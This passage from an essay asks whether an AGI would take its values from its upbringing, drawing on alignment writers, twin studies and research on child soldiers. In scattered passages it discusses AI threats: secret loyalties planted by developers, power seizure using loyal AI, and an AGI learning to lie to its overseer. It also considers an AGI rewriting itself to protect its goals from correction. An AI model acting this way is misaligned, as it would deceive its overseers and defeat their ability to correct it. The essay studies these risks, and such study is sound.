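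But nine in ten is a generous assumption. The inspector would have to notice things the raisers missed, and an inspector who used the raisers' own tests would mostly repeat their mistakes. A secret loyalty would be even harder to find, because whoever planted it would have tried to hide it from inspectors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still recommend audits for secret loyalties, along with strong security and giving several organisations access to the most powerful systems. An inspector would also need an answer before the AGI had done anything important, whereas the Bucharest researchers could wait ten years to see how the children turned out.

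An inspection is also useless unless someone can act on a bad result. Croeser and Eckersley reject parenting by punishment and reward, and suggest that people might one day have to reconsider simply switching off an AGI that seemed disobedient or even dangerous. Their reasons are moral, since an AGI might be conscious. But parents who give a child freedom can rely on society to restrain it if they have raised it badly. Until something could restrain an AGI in the same way, giving up the power to stop it would make its safety depend even more on its upbringing.

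Someone has to hold that power, and a developer who could overrule the inspector would face no real check. Governments are the obvious candidates, but Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might use loyal AI to seize power. A government with sole authority to approve or alter an AGI would in effect be another raiser. Dividing the authority, for instance among a regulator, a court and a legislature, would make it harder for one leader to misuse, but would also slow decisions when an AGI had to be stopped quickly.

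## The view that upbringing works only through innate drives

People who hope to raise a safe AGI and people who worry about who will raise it both assume that an AGI would take its values from its upbringing. Others doubt this, arguing that children respond to love and cruelty because of innate drives, and that a machine without such drives could go through the same childhood and keep its original aims.

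### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a science fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize and fly through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this and takes it to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too. A real lever would be useless there, because the machinery it operates would still be on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to give an AI loving parents are making the captain's mistake, because the parents are like the lever and the machinery is in the child's brain.

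The mistake is easy to make because parents vary much more obviously than the way children's brains respond to them. Some parents are kind and others are cruel, so anyone can see that parents matter. People overlook the brain's role because nearly every child has a brain that responds to parents.

Yudkowsky compares this to an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. Such an animal needs more complicated genes than one whose coat is always thick, because its body must also detect the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who moved the animal to a cold place and watched its coat thicken might still think the cold alone was responsible. Yudkowsky regards the human tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred as the same sort of conditional response, which natural selection favoured in creatures that lived in groups.

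Children's inborn response is not always to copy what they hear or see. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages, which arise when children hear a makeshift mixture of languages and grow up speaking a language with a full grammar. Linguists disagree about how much of that grammar the children supply. Yudkowsky also thinks Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood makes humans selfless. If he is right, inborn drives make indoctrination possible but also limit what it can achieve.

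The essay is less convincing about how a machine would acquire its responses. Yudkowsky asks whether programmers would write, line by line, the code that makes a slighted AI hate them, but developers of neural networks do not write responses this way, and training often produces behaviour that nobody designed. A network that learned from human writing might pick up how people react to insults without having any human drives. Yudkowsky is right that something in the machine has to turn experience into values, but this need not be the mechanism that evolved in humans, and the machine's developers need not understand it.

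### Instincts plus experience

Byrnes, who told Viteri that a loving family would have no effect on a rock, holds a similar view. His formula is that suitable innate social instincts plus suitable life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals and values. He calls this somewhat oversimplified, but he still endorsed it in a January 2026 revision.

His other examples are a wolf and a chimpanzee, which people occasionally try to raise as family. They are better tests than the rock because both can learn and form attachments. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and treated her like their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to obey simple commands but not to talk, while the boy began to imitate her food calls. Byrnes is more concerned that such upbringings can end badly. Travis, a chimpanzee who lived with a Connecticut family almost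 from birth, blinded and maimed his owner's friend in 2009.

The plus sign in the formula is a little misleading, because the examples suggest that extra love can't make up for missing instincts. Multiplication would be closer, since the result is then zero whenever instincts are zero, whatever the family does.

Even the right instincts do not determine what a person will want. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, Byrnes pointed out that many people with a normal sex drive choose to be celibate. An engineer who copied a drive perfectly could still be surprised by the goals it produced. Byrnes also expects any real AGI to fall outside the human range in several ways. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and the engineers' copy of human instincts would be incomplete. Its developers therefore couldn't assume that it would turn out decent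 because most well-raised people do. They would need to know how particular instincts and experiences combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody knows this yet.

### A family after the drives

In their 2017 paper *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues proposed that developers of brain-like AGI should first build human-like drives into it and then raise it in a loving family. They suggested that drives towards social contact may be necessary for intelligence as well as for friendliness. If so, developers would have a practical reason to include such drives even if they cared little about safety.

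Byrnes agrees that the drives come first and thinks a loving family would probably work once they were in place. He doubts that such a family is necessary or practical, mainly because an AGI might learn much faster than a child. At a thousand times human speed, it could gain twenty years of experience in about a week. If its raisers also insisted on 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, those hours alone would take seven months, day and night, and a rival team that skipped them would finish much sooner. Ten copies of the AGI could talk to ten people at once and pool what they learned, which would cut the time to about three weeks.

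Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mostly by watching people on video, which a developer can speed up. He believes that children, too, learn more from watching others than Western parents tend to assume. If he is wrong, the pressure to finish first would push developers towards a worse upbringing.

Jilk, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, still wants to bring up an AGI "much like a human child" because people know far more about children than about any alien design. He admits in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* that it might absorb human shortcomings and that nobody could know its adult goals in advance. One of his co-authors writes in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he still accepts much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its optimism. He argues that human social instincts are hard to copy, and that even people who have them behave well only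 in particular social conditions, which would not apply to an AGI. The second objection is more damaging because better neuroscience would not remove it.

### The four combinations

Combining the presence or absence of human-like drives with a good or bad upbringing gives four cases. The lower row follows Yudkowsky's argument.

| | Good upbringing | Bad upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like drives** | Usually a decent adult | Sometimes a cruel or fanatical adult; child soldiers belong here |
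| **No human-like drives** | Love does not make it kind | Mistreatment does not make it hate |

In the lower row, upbringing makes no difference to whether the machine is kind. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Loving parents would not change that aim, nor would cruel ones make it resent people. The lack of resentment is only mildly reassuring, since a machine indifferent to people could still kill them because they were in the way.

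If an AGI belonged in this row, its safety would depend mainly on whoever designed its aims. Raising it to be kind would not work, and the claim that it is only as safe as its raiser would be false. A raiser could still do harm by teaching it dangerous skills, but that would change its abilities, not its aims.

Every child soldier belongs in the upper right cell. To learn whether upbringing works without human drives, a researcher would have to compare the upper row with the lower one. Even the strongest possible evidence that armed groups can change children's values would not allow that comparison, because it would add no cases to the lower row. The Bucharest trial would not allow it either, since all its subjects were human.

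Real machines might fall between these cases, because a developer could copy some human drives and miss others, or get their strengths wrong. One critic of Jilk's essay warned that such errors quickly reduce safety, since a mind very close to the human norm could still be dangerously deluded.

### How indoctrination uses inborn drives

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the rewards that people get from one another into four kinds: pleasure in a friend's happiness, in a friend's good opinion of them, in an enemy's suffering, and in provoking an enemy. He suggests that one system in the brain produces all four, depending on whether it treats the other person as a friend or an enemy. Researchers have not established this hypothesis. But if it is roughly right, someone who wants to indoctrinate a child would not need to create a new drive, only to change whom the child regards as friends and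 enemies.

The group first gains influence over a child through attachment. A child far from home still needs someone to depend on, and a commander who provides food and protection may become that person. An experiment by psychologists at the University of Southern California suggests how this attachment might grow. Participants who received rewards when another person was happy came to care more about that person, and their concern continued after the rewards stopped. The effect was small, and conditions in a laboratory are very different from those in a rebel camp. Still, a boy who ate well whenever his commander was pleased would be learning the same association, under much greater pressure.

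The wish for approval could then lead a child to value obedience. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a man called Bob whose friends all love wine. Bob enjoys their approval when he talks about wine, then enjoys imagining their approval when they are absent, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. In the same way, a boy whose commander admired good marksmen could become proud of his shooting and care about it even when alone. His behaviour would look much the same at every stage.

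Revenge requires seeing someone as an enemy. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents have to choose between pizza and sushi. Beth's campaign for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to feel towards her as she would towards an enemy, and punishing Beth becomes satisfying. A recruiter can use a much greater injury, by telling a boy that government soldiers killed his parents, which may be true, and offering him a chance to kill some of those soldiers.

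The same drives can work against the recruiter. An abducted boy may stay attached to his parents and see his abductors as the enemy, and sympathy for victims may also hold him back. Groups such as the Lord's Resistance Army have tried to overcome this resistance by cutting abducted children off from home. A child without any such drives would not want the commander's approval, which would make him harder to indoctrinate in one way, but he would also have no sympathy or loyalty to hold him back.

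People can be loyal to a group without having been personally harmed by its rivals. Cikara and colleagues (2014) found that people in competing groups felt more empathy for their own side and tended to take pleasure in the other side's misfortunes. This gap in empathy came mainly from antipathy to outsiders, with little sign of unusual empathy for insiders, and it persisted after the participants' own side had won. It weakened when the researchers gave cues that made the groups seem less unified. Armies and rebel groups generally use uniforms, drill and songs to make themselves seem more unified.

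### Fighters who felt like family

Some psychologists study an extreme form of group loyalty called identity fusion, in which a person feels one with a group and experiences its fate as their own. Harvey Whitehouse, Brian McQuinn and colleagues measured it among 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. Most had been civilians until that year. The researchers showed them pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for a group, that overlapped to different degrees, and asked which picture matched their relationship to each group. *Brothers in Arms* (2014) reports that nearly all the men chose complete overlap for their families, and nearly all chose it for their battalions too.

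The researchers then made the men choose the one group with which they felt most fused. Of those who had fought at the front, 45 percent chose their battalion, compared with 28 percent of those who had provided logistical support. So nearly half of the frontline fighters chose a group they had joined within the past year over the family they grew up in.

Combat may have strengthened the bond, since shared danger seems likely to bring people together. Or the men who already felt closest to their comrades may have gone to the front while others took safer jobs. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, because the men answered it only once and their roles were not assigned at random. Most of them were also volunteers, and men in the same battalion had often chosen to be together. The survey is therefore good evidence that loyalty to comrades can rival loyalty to kin, but much weaker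 evidence that a commander can produce such loyalty in an abducted child.

Caring deeply does not ensure that a person cares about good things. The fighters Whitehouse and colleagues studied were willing to risk their lives for one another because of a capacity for attachment that anybody raising a child would want to encourage. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) points out that drug cartels care about their operation just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own.

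Giving an AGI human drives would therefore also make it susceptible to indoctrination. An AGI that wanted its raisers' approval might later want the approval of a flattering user, or come to resent people that user described as enemies. A stranger might be able to corrupt such an AGI through conversation alone, whereas corrupting an AGI without these drives would probably require access to its files or training. Careful raisers could keep bad influences away at first, but Byrnes expects experience in the outside world to outweigh most of an AGI's childhood.

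### Kindness that does not depend on treatment

Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to program unconditional kindness into an AGI than kindness that appears only in response to kind and fairly strict parents. An unconditionally kind AGI would not turn cruel if somebody mistreated it, so its kindness would not depend on who raised it.

Unconditional kindness may be harder to build than Yudkowsky's comparison with fur suggests. A thick coat is the same whether or not the animal needs cold weather to grow it, but kindness requires a lot of knowledge about what people want and what hurts them, and somebody has to supply that knowledge. A child's inborn ability to learn languages is complicated, but building in English itself, with all its words and idioms, would be harder still. A drive to learn from kind people might likewise be easier to build than a complete set of kind values. Yudkowsky accepts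 that an AI must get some information from its environment, so the two proposals could be combined in an AI that has a fixed wish to help people and learns from experience how to do it.

Mothers are a partial precedent, since they often keep caring for babies who scream at them all night. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. An article on the website illuminem interprets this as a call to build the drive itself rather than a list of rules, and notes that a mother's brain comes to find infants attractive instead of aversive. But maternal care in animals is usually selective. An elephant may trample someone to protect her calf, and an AGI's developers would have to specify whom it should protect.

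A fixed concern for people's happiness could also go badly wrong. Byrnes fears that an AGI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips. He thinks the wish for approval counteracts such outcomes in humans, because it leads people to respect others' preferences and take pride in following social norms. He would therefore include this wish in an AGI, even though it is one of the drives a commander can use most easily.

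### Weakening the harmful drives

Byrnes wants to leave out the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. In his scheme this would be simple, because a developer could keep the AGI's innate friend-or-enemy setting permanently on "friend". The findings of Cikara and colleagues are encouraging because, if group bias comes mostly from dislike of outsiders, a developer might remove much of it without making the AGI care less about anyone.

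Animal breeders have already altered drives in roughly this way. Starting in 1959, Soviet geneticists bred the tamest farm foxes in each generation and gave the animals little contact with people. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, reported that 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation and 35 percent in the twentieth were as eager for human company as dogs are. The keepers had not raised these foxes more lovingly than other farm foxes. However, the breeders could test thousands of animals, and a fox that was less tame than it looked could do little damage.

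Removing a drive may also remove something useful. Psychologists at Emory University (2018) reviewed research on schadenfreude, the pleasure people take in others' misfortunes, and divided it into forms that concern aggression, rivalry and justice. They consider the forms separable but interrelated. If they are right, an AGI that could not enjoy a rival's failure might also care less about seeing a wrongdoer caught. Byrnes replies that an AGI could oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. He worries more that an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it, because people may understand one another's emotions partly by briefly feeling them. He suggests that an AGI might need a very weak form of spite, perhaps only during training.

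An AGI also would not need spite to do terrible things. The Libyan fighters' readiness to die for their comrades did not depend on hatred, and a soldier can kill because people he admires expect it. An indoctrinator might persuade the AGI that certain people did not count as people, and then even permanently friendly feelings towards people would not protect them. Humans feel little for bacteria, and some feel a good deal for teddy bears, so sympathy depends on what the brain treats as a fellow creature. Byrnes considers this an unsolved problem for his own plan.

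### Choosing whom the AGI admires

Parents can only hope that their teenager admires them rather than a badly behaved classmate. Byrnes suggests that a developer could choose whom an AGI admires, for instance with software that recognised chosen people on video and made the AGI regard them favourably. The AGI would then tend to imitate those people and adopt their values, and a stranger would find it much harder to win its admiration.

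Byrnes sees a flaw in relying on this. Suppose the AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh. It can sometimes win that approval without being honest, so it will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, and it may be happy to lie to Hugh when it can get away with it. Byrnes would rather give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hope these grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way. He expects this plan to fail too, but prefers it because the others look worse.

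Controlling whom an AGI admires would also give its developer more power than any commander has. A cult leader has to win his followers' devotion and can lose it if they discover that he has deceived them. A developer might set an AGI to admire him, prevent later experience from changing this, and make a million copies. He could instead have it admire several people who disagreed with one another, or people long dead, who could not give it new orders. But he would still choose them, and whoever controlled the setting after him could replace them.

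## The view that upbringing has less lasting power than it seems

A developer who chose whom a young AGI admired would be counting on that early influence to last. Research on families gives some reason to doubt that it would. Adults who grew up in the same home are not much more alike in personality than you would expect from their genes. Some researchers conclude from this that upbringing has much weaker lasting effects than most people believe.

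If this view is right, raising an AGI kindly might achieve little, but a bad raiser might also do less lasting harm. It would also weaken the claim that armed groups and extremist families make children violent, though how much depends on what the studies measure and which families they include.

### How the studies separate genes from upbringing

Comparing parents with their children cannot separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, since most parents provide both. Comparing identical twins with fraternal twins is more useful. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, the extra similarity probably comes from genes.

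Researchers use this to divide the differences between people in a population into three shares, which add up to 1. The share that goes with genetic differences, A, is the trait's heritability. The shared environment, C, consists of the influences that make people raised in the same home alike. The remainder, E, includes separate friends, accidents, illness and errors of measurement. Identical twins have both A and C in common, so the correlation between them is A + C. For fraternal twins it is A/2 + C. With a little algebra:

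- A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)
- C = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation
- E = 1 − identical correlation

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, give figures from an earlier German sample for right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and strong authority. After correction for measurement error, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins' at 0.60. These correlations imply that genetic differences (A) account for 56% of the variation in scores, the environment twins share (C) for 32%, and the environment they don't share (E) for 12%.

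The simple formulas can misestimate the effect of shared environment. Authoritarian people tend to marry each other, so their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, which makes the estimate too high. Genes that matter only in combination make it too low, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few. Adoption studies avoid both problems. Adopted children are no more genetically similar to the family that raises them than to strangers, so a resemblance suggests that the home had an effect, provided the agency did not match children to similar families.

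"Shared environment" is also not quite the same as upbringing. If a father's sermons make one twin devout and the other an atheist, the sermons have had a large effect on both, but that effect counts towards E because it made the twins less alike. If both twins pick up an idea from the same teacher, the teacher's influence counts towards C even if their parents never heard of the idea. An influence that affects everyone equally counts towards nothing, since it cannot explain why people differ. If every school in a country taught the same hatred equally well, schooling would explain none of the differences in hatred in a twin study there.

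Heritability is just as easy to misread. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, argue that it does not show what causes a trait. Suppose an armed group gave rifles only to the biggest boys, and fighting then made those boys cruel. Genes for size would be correlated with cruelty, so a researcher would find that cruelty was heritable even though the group had caused it.

### From personality to values

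These studies typically attribute about half of the differences in adult personality in rich countries to genes, about half to E and almost nothing to the shared environment. Byrnes reviews them in *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025). Knowing that someone's adoptive parents divorced, or had trouble with anger or drugs, would barely help predict whether that person became an anxious adult. But anxiety doesn't determine a person's values, since an anxious person can be a pacifist or a fanatic. Political attitudes are closer to what matters for an AGI.

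Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly and genes had no detectable influence. Among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, genes had a sizeable influence, which remained stable throughout adult life. This suggests that teenagers absorb their parents' politics and then, once free to choose their own friends and newspapers, drift towards views that suit them. The evidence is limited because the adults were a different group of people from the children, and those who leave home by their early twenties may already differ from those who stay.

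Parental influence does not always disappear. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over thirty. Parents had influenced most of the seven attitudes measured, both through genes and by other means. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism, the belief that people should be more equal. This is important evidence against the strongest version of the sceptical view, because egalitarianism is the kind of value that parents might hope to teach and that extremists might want to destroy.

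Research on authoritarianism bears more directly on extremism. In the 1940s and 1950s Erich Fromm and Theodor Adorno argued that harsh, strict parents produce adults who want strong leaders and harsh treatment for minorities. In *Authoritarianism revisited*, McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues point out that such theories wrongly took similarity within families as proof that parents teach these attitudes. In later twin studies, genetic differences accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in authoritarianism, and environments that twins share accounted for another 10 to 30 percent. Harsh parents may therefore have authoritarian children partly because they pass on their genes.

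Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, surveyed Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71, including 708 complete pairs. Besides authoritarianism, they measured social dominance orientation, the wish for some groups to rank above others, which predicts prejudice and willingness to join in violent persecution. Their best-fitting model included an effect of shared environment for authoritarianism, but not for dominance, altruism or trust in other people. So childhood apparently still affected authoritarianism about forty years later, while any effect on the others was too small for the study to detect. The altruism result is the weakest, because it came from five questions about acts such as giving blood, and the answers were not very consistent with one another.

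Kandler and colleagues found a similar contrast in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. The environment that parents provided influenced authoritarianism but had no significant effect on the wish for dominance. They suggest that authoritarianism concerns order and obedience, which families deal with every day, while rivalry between groups mostly takes place outside the home. About 17 percent of the differences in authoritarianism came from parents both passing on genes for authoritarianism and providing an authoritarian home, so that share cannot be attributed to genes or upbringing alone.

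The researchers had expected genetic influence to grow with age, as Hatemi and colleagues found, but it did not grow significantly. For authoritarianism, the influence of surroundings that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings grew from negligible at 15 to significant among the adults. This may be because the twins had the same friends or influenced each other. This surprising result needs confirmation, because the three age groups were born in different years and the survey used only four questions for each attitude.

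Upbringing has its clearest lasting effects on which groups people belong to. According to research Byrnes cites, the shared environment strongly influences which party Americans support and which religion people belong to, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. Even this influence may not come mainly from parents. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* reports that in 4,852 parent–child pairs, fewer than half of the children correctly identified their parents' party and adopted it. Byrnes suspects that much of the influence comes from friends and local culture, and that parents contribute by choosing where to live.

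An armed group might likewise teach a boy which side he is on and who his enemies are without changing how aggressive or compassionate he is. That would be a smaller change than people usually mean by indoctrination, but it could still be dangerous. A fairly gentle man may take part in a massacre if he has never doubted who the enemy is.

### Peers and armed groups

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer on psychology, argued in her 1998 book *The Nurture Assumption* that peers shape children's personalities more than parents do. On her account, children learn how to behave at home and how to behave elsewhere separately. They learn the second from the group of children they identify with, and it is what they need as adults. Her best-known example is the children of immigrants, who usually grow up with their friends' accent even if their parents never lose their original one.

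Byrnes has a related explanation, based on whom children admire. Toddlers admire their parents to some extent, but children also admire slightly older children, who are doing things the younger ones will soon need to do. Admiration for parents typically weakens as children grow up and often turns negative at puberty. Byrnes objects to saying that adults "socialize" children, because the child's brain determines whom the child admires and what the child copies.

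The evidence that peers shape children is weaker than the evidence that parents don't. Friends may be alike because they chose each other for their similarities, rather than because they influenced each other. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026) compared 1,905 Australian students with some 4,000 of their relatives and friends, but could not show who had influenced whom. Other researchers have tested whether measurable differences between siblings' peers explain why the siblings turn out differently. Byrnes reports that they found no effect distinguishable from zero.

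An armed group is partly a peer group. Its commanders are adults, but a young recruit spends much of the day with other boys, some of them a little older and already good with weapons. Harris and Byrnes would expect him to admire boys like these. Unlike a father, who has to compete with his son's friends, a commander can choose a recruit's friends and keep everyone else away. If Harris is right, armed groups should have more influence than parents do. Their influence should also weaken once a boy leaves and finds new friends, which evidence from returned child soldiers can help to test.

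Byrnes thinks evolution made children resistant to indoctrination. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in the 1970s that parents and children have partly different evolutionary interests, so a child who believed whatever suited its parents would often lose out. A commander's interests differ even more from a child soldier's. But this argument applies only to beliefs that work against the child. In a camp where the leaders kill doubters, a boy who sincerely believes may be safer than one who has to pretend all day.

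### Homes outside the usual range

The main reply to the sceptics is that twin and adoption studies mostly sample ordinary homes. Agencies screen people who want to adopt, and few violent or desperately poor couples pass. Almost no family in these samples arms a young child. Stoolmiller (1999) discusses what this narrow range of family environments implies for adoption research. The studies can show that the differences between ordinary homes matter little, but they aren't direct evidence about a home unlike any of them.

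Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose hostility scores have a variance of 20, and differences in upbringing contribute 1 of the 20. Upbringing then explains 5 percent of the variance, which most people would call negligible. The standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. It is 1 for upbringing and about 4.5 for hostility as a whole. A home one standard deviation harsher than average therefore raises a child's score by 1 unit, or about 0.2 standard deviations of hostility, which is too little for anyone to notice.

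Now suppose an armed group is six standard deviations harsher than the average home. If harshness followed a bell curve, fewer than one home in 500 million would be that harsh, so a study of a few thousand families would almost certainly not include one. A child raised by the group would score 6 units higher on hostility, or 1.3 standard deviations. If people more than two standard deviations above the average are dangerous, about 2 percent of ordinary people are dangerous, compared with about 25 percent of children raised by the group. The upbringing would make a child roughly eleven times as likely to become dangerous, but about three-quarters of the group's children would not become dangerous.

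The result depends heavily on the share that upbringing explains.

| Share of differences that upbringing explains | Shift from a home 1 standard deviation out | 3 out | 6 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

*Shifts are in standard deviations of the trait.*

A study of several hundred twin pairs is too small to distinguish reliably between upbringing explaining 1 percent of the variation and explaining 5 percent. The difference hardly matters for ordinary parents, but in the most extreme home, the effect of upbringing would be more than twice as large at 5 percent as at 1 percent.

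These figures assume a linear effect, in which each further step away from the ordinary home changes the child by the same amount. The true effect could level off, since there may be a limit to how hostile anyone can become. It could also steepen, if children cope with moderate harshness but not with terror. The same home also affects children differently. Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting*, found that the adoptive home had more influence on whether Swedish adoptees voted if their biological mothers had not voted. Finally, a rebel camp's effects may depend on things that ordinary homes lack, such as forcing a child to kill, and standard deviations could not then measure how far the camp is from an ordinary home.

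Still, large changes in environment have shifted highly heritable traits in real populations. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War. That is more than one standard deviation, about the size of the shift in the worked example. Height is not a value, but the example shows that a highly heritable trait can still change a lot.

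For Byrnes, the rule that parents matter little covers only reasonably common middle-class practices. Besides abuse and neglect, he exempts severe poverty and unusual skill. He imagines a child whose adoptive father is David Burns, a psychiatrist who says he can often relieve stubborn depression in a single two-hour session. Such a child might learn to manage emotions unusually well for life, and twin studies could not detect the effect because hardly any parent has this skill. The exemption for unusual skill supports the hope of raising an AGI well, because the method need not resemble ordinary parenting, though somebody would still have to find it.

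Another exception is that upbringing can teach a child about options they wouldn't otherwise know. Byrnes gives the example of Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana. A child who grows up there is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, even without any special love for the place, because most Americans have never heard of it. Parents don't need to introduce children to dishonesty or vanity, because everyone eventually tries being dishonest or vain and discovers whether it suits them. But a boy who grew up in a militia knows how to live by the gun and whom to ask, which most people don't, so he might return to it in hard times even if he never valued it.

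### An AGI that goes on learning

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward), Byrnes argues that parents do not have great influence over their children's goals, even though he thinks people learn their goals during their lives. One reason he gives is that people never stop learning. A child learns what is rewarding around its parents, then among friends, and later as an adult. Moving house, changing jobs and falling in love all expose people to other ways of living, and they tend to keep the ones that suit them best.

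Parents also control less of a child's reward than they think. They praise a child a few times a day, and may do so even after the child has misbehaved unseen. If the child enjoys defiant thoughts, that pleasure reinforces each one immediately, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Developers might have more control than parents, since they could inspect some of an AGI's thoughts and attach rewards to them directly.

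Byrnes admits that some early learning lasts, such as regional accents and certain phobias. One commenter thought this might happen more often than he allows, because there are so many possible ways to live that a person who starts with one may not reach a very different one within a lifetime, even if nothing prevents it.

On this view, developers choose a brain-like AGI's childhood but not the world it later works in. If the AGI keeps learning, it will settle into whatever suits its drives and that world. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a starting point, that designers who want an AGI to stay safe for a long time should "mostly forget about the childhood environment". An AGI raised to be honest would probably learn to lie if it found that lying got it more of what its drives made it want. A grown child who moves to a distant city may similarly drop habits that made sense only at home.

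The argument should worry anyone who relies on a good upbringing to give an AGI good values. It is somewhat reassuring about AGIs that are raised badly, because good drives and a decent society might eventually undo the damage, but only if the AGI has enough time to change before it does serious harm. Byrnes calls his starting point oversimplified.

He argues this partly because he expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. People who leave a cult may have decades to reconsider what it taught them. An AGI that gained great power soon after training would use it according to the values it learned in training, and any values it would have developed ten years later might make no difference.

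An AGI might also be able to make its early desires permanent. Code is easier to alter than a brain, so an AGI that wanted to keep its present goals could change itself to protect them from later learning. Its raisers would then regain the lasting influence that continual learning had seemed to take away. This would preserve any kindness they had taught it, but if they had made it cruel, it would remove the main hope of correction.

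Byrnes also expects that an AGI's childhood could be far outside the range of human childhoods. A developer could give it a single teacher, no peers and the same lesson a million times. The worked example at least extrapolated from an effect measured in ordinary homes, but nobody has raised a population of AGIs to measure. A small effect of parenting in Norway or Germany therefore gives little reason to expect a small effect on an AGI.

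Developers could keep an AGI's upbringing from fading by switching off its learning before they released it. Its upbringing, including any mistakes its raisers made, would then affect it for as long as it existed. But if an AGI has to keep learning in order to cope with the world, as Bieger and colleagues argued, developers would be under pressure to switch the learning back on.

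## Whether armed groups change what children value or only what they do

Twin and adoption studies include almost no homes as harsh as a rebel camp, so evidence about the camps has to come from people who lived in them. Some of the best evidence concerns the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which began fighting the Ugandan government in the late 1980s under Joseph Kony, a spirit medium. Few civilians supported the LRA, even among Kony's own people, the Acholi, so it took recruits by force. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) estimates that it abducted 60,000 to 80,000 people. About 82 percent eventually escaped and survived, so researchers could ask many of them whether they had ever believed in the cause or only followed orders.

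### How the rebels held their captives

LRA parties of ten to fifteen fighters raided isolated homesteads, often at night, and made everyone able-bodied carry the loot. Kony often told the fighters to release children under eleven and adults past their mid-twenties once the loot had arrived. The rebels tied up more than half of their captives in the first few days. On the first day's march, they deliberately doubled back so that the captives wouldn't know the way home. While Sudan sheltered the LRA, the rebels took captives to bases there as quickly as possible.

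Among former captives, 54 percent reported a severe beating, compared with 12 percent of young people the LRA never abducted. The rebels forced 26 percent of the captives to harm or kill a civilian, and 12 percent to do this to a relative or close friend. Captives who tried to escape risked a beating or death, and commanders often made other captives carry out the punishment.

Forced killing may harden a child to violence. Beber and Blattman think its more important effect was to make captives afraid to go home, because their families and neighbours might reject them. *Cohort profile*, an account of a study of war-affected young people in northern Uganda, calls this strategy "burning the bridge". A child in this position may want to go home as much as ever, but he no longer expects to be welcome.

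Commanders added to this fear with false claims. They told captives that rebels would find and kill anyone who escaped, or the escapee's family. In 2000 the government offered an amnesty to all but the most senior officers. Kony apparently responded by banning radios, and commanders told captives who had heard about the offer that it was a trick and that the army would kill them.

Rituals frightened captives too, but also offered them a new identity. Most people who spent two weeks or more with the LRA went through a ceremony with prayers and holy oil. One former captive explained that after a cleansing with water "you are now someone new and have no relatives", so captives had to kill a relative if a commander ordered it. Kony could supposedly track escapees by the smell of the oil. Few Acholi doubted that Kony had spiritual powers, and the main disagreement was over whether the spirits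 were good.

The LRA later moved into countries where its captives did not share its language. For *Abducted children and youth in Lord's Resistance Army*, Kelly, Branham and Decker (2016) interviewed 34 people about its methods in northeastern Congo. Fighters beat captives for talking to one another or using their own language, which forced them to learn Acholi. Some captives received new names. Each child joined the household of an older fighter and his captive "wives", and ranked lowest in it. Only seven of the 34 had been captives, so much of this account is second-hand.

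After about a year, commanders tested a boy's loyalty by sending him on errands, such as fetching water, and trained him as a fighter if he kept coming back. A boy who was lost or afraid could have passed this test as easily as a loyal one.

### Why the abductions are a natural experiment

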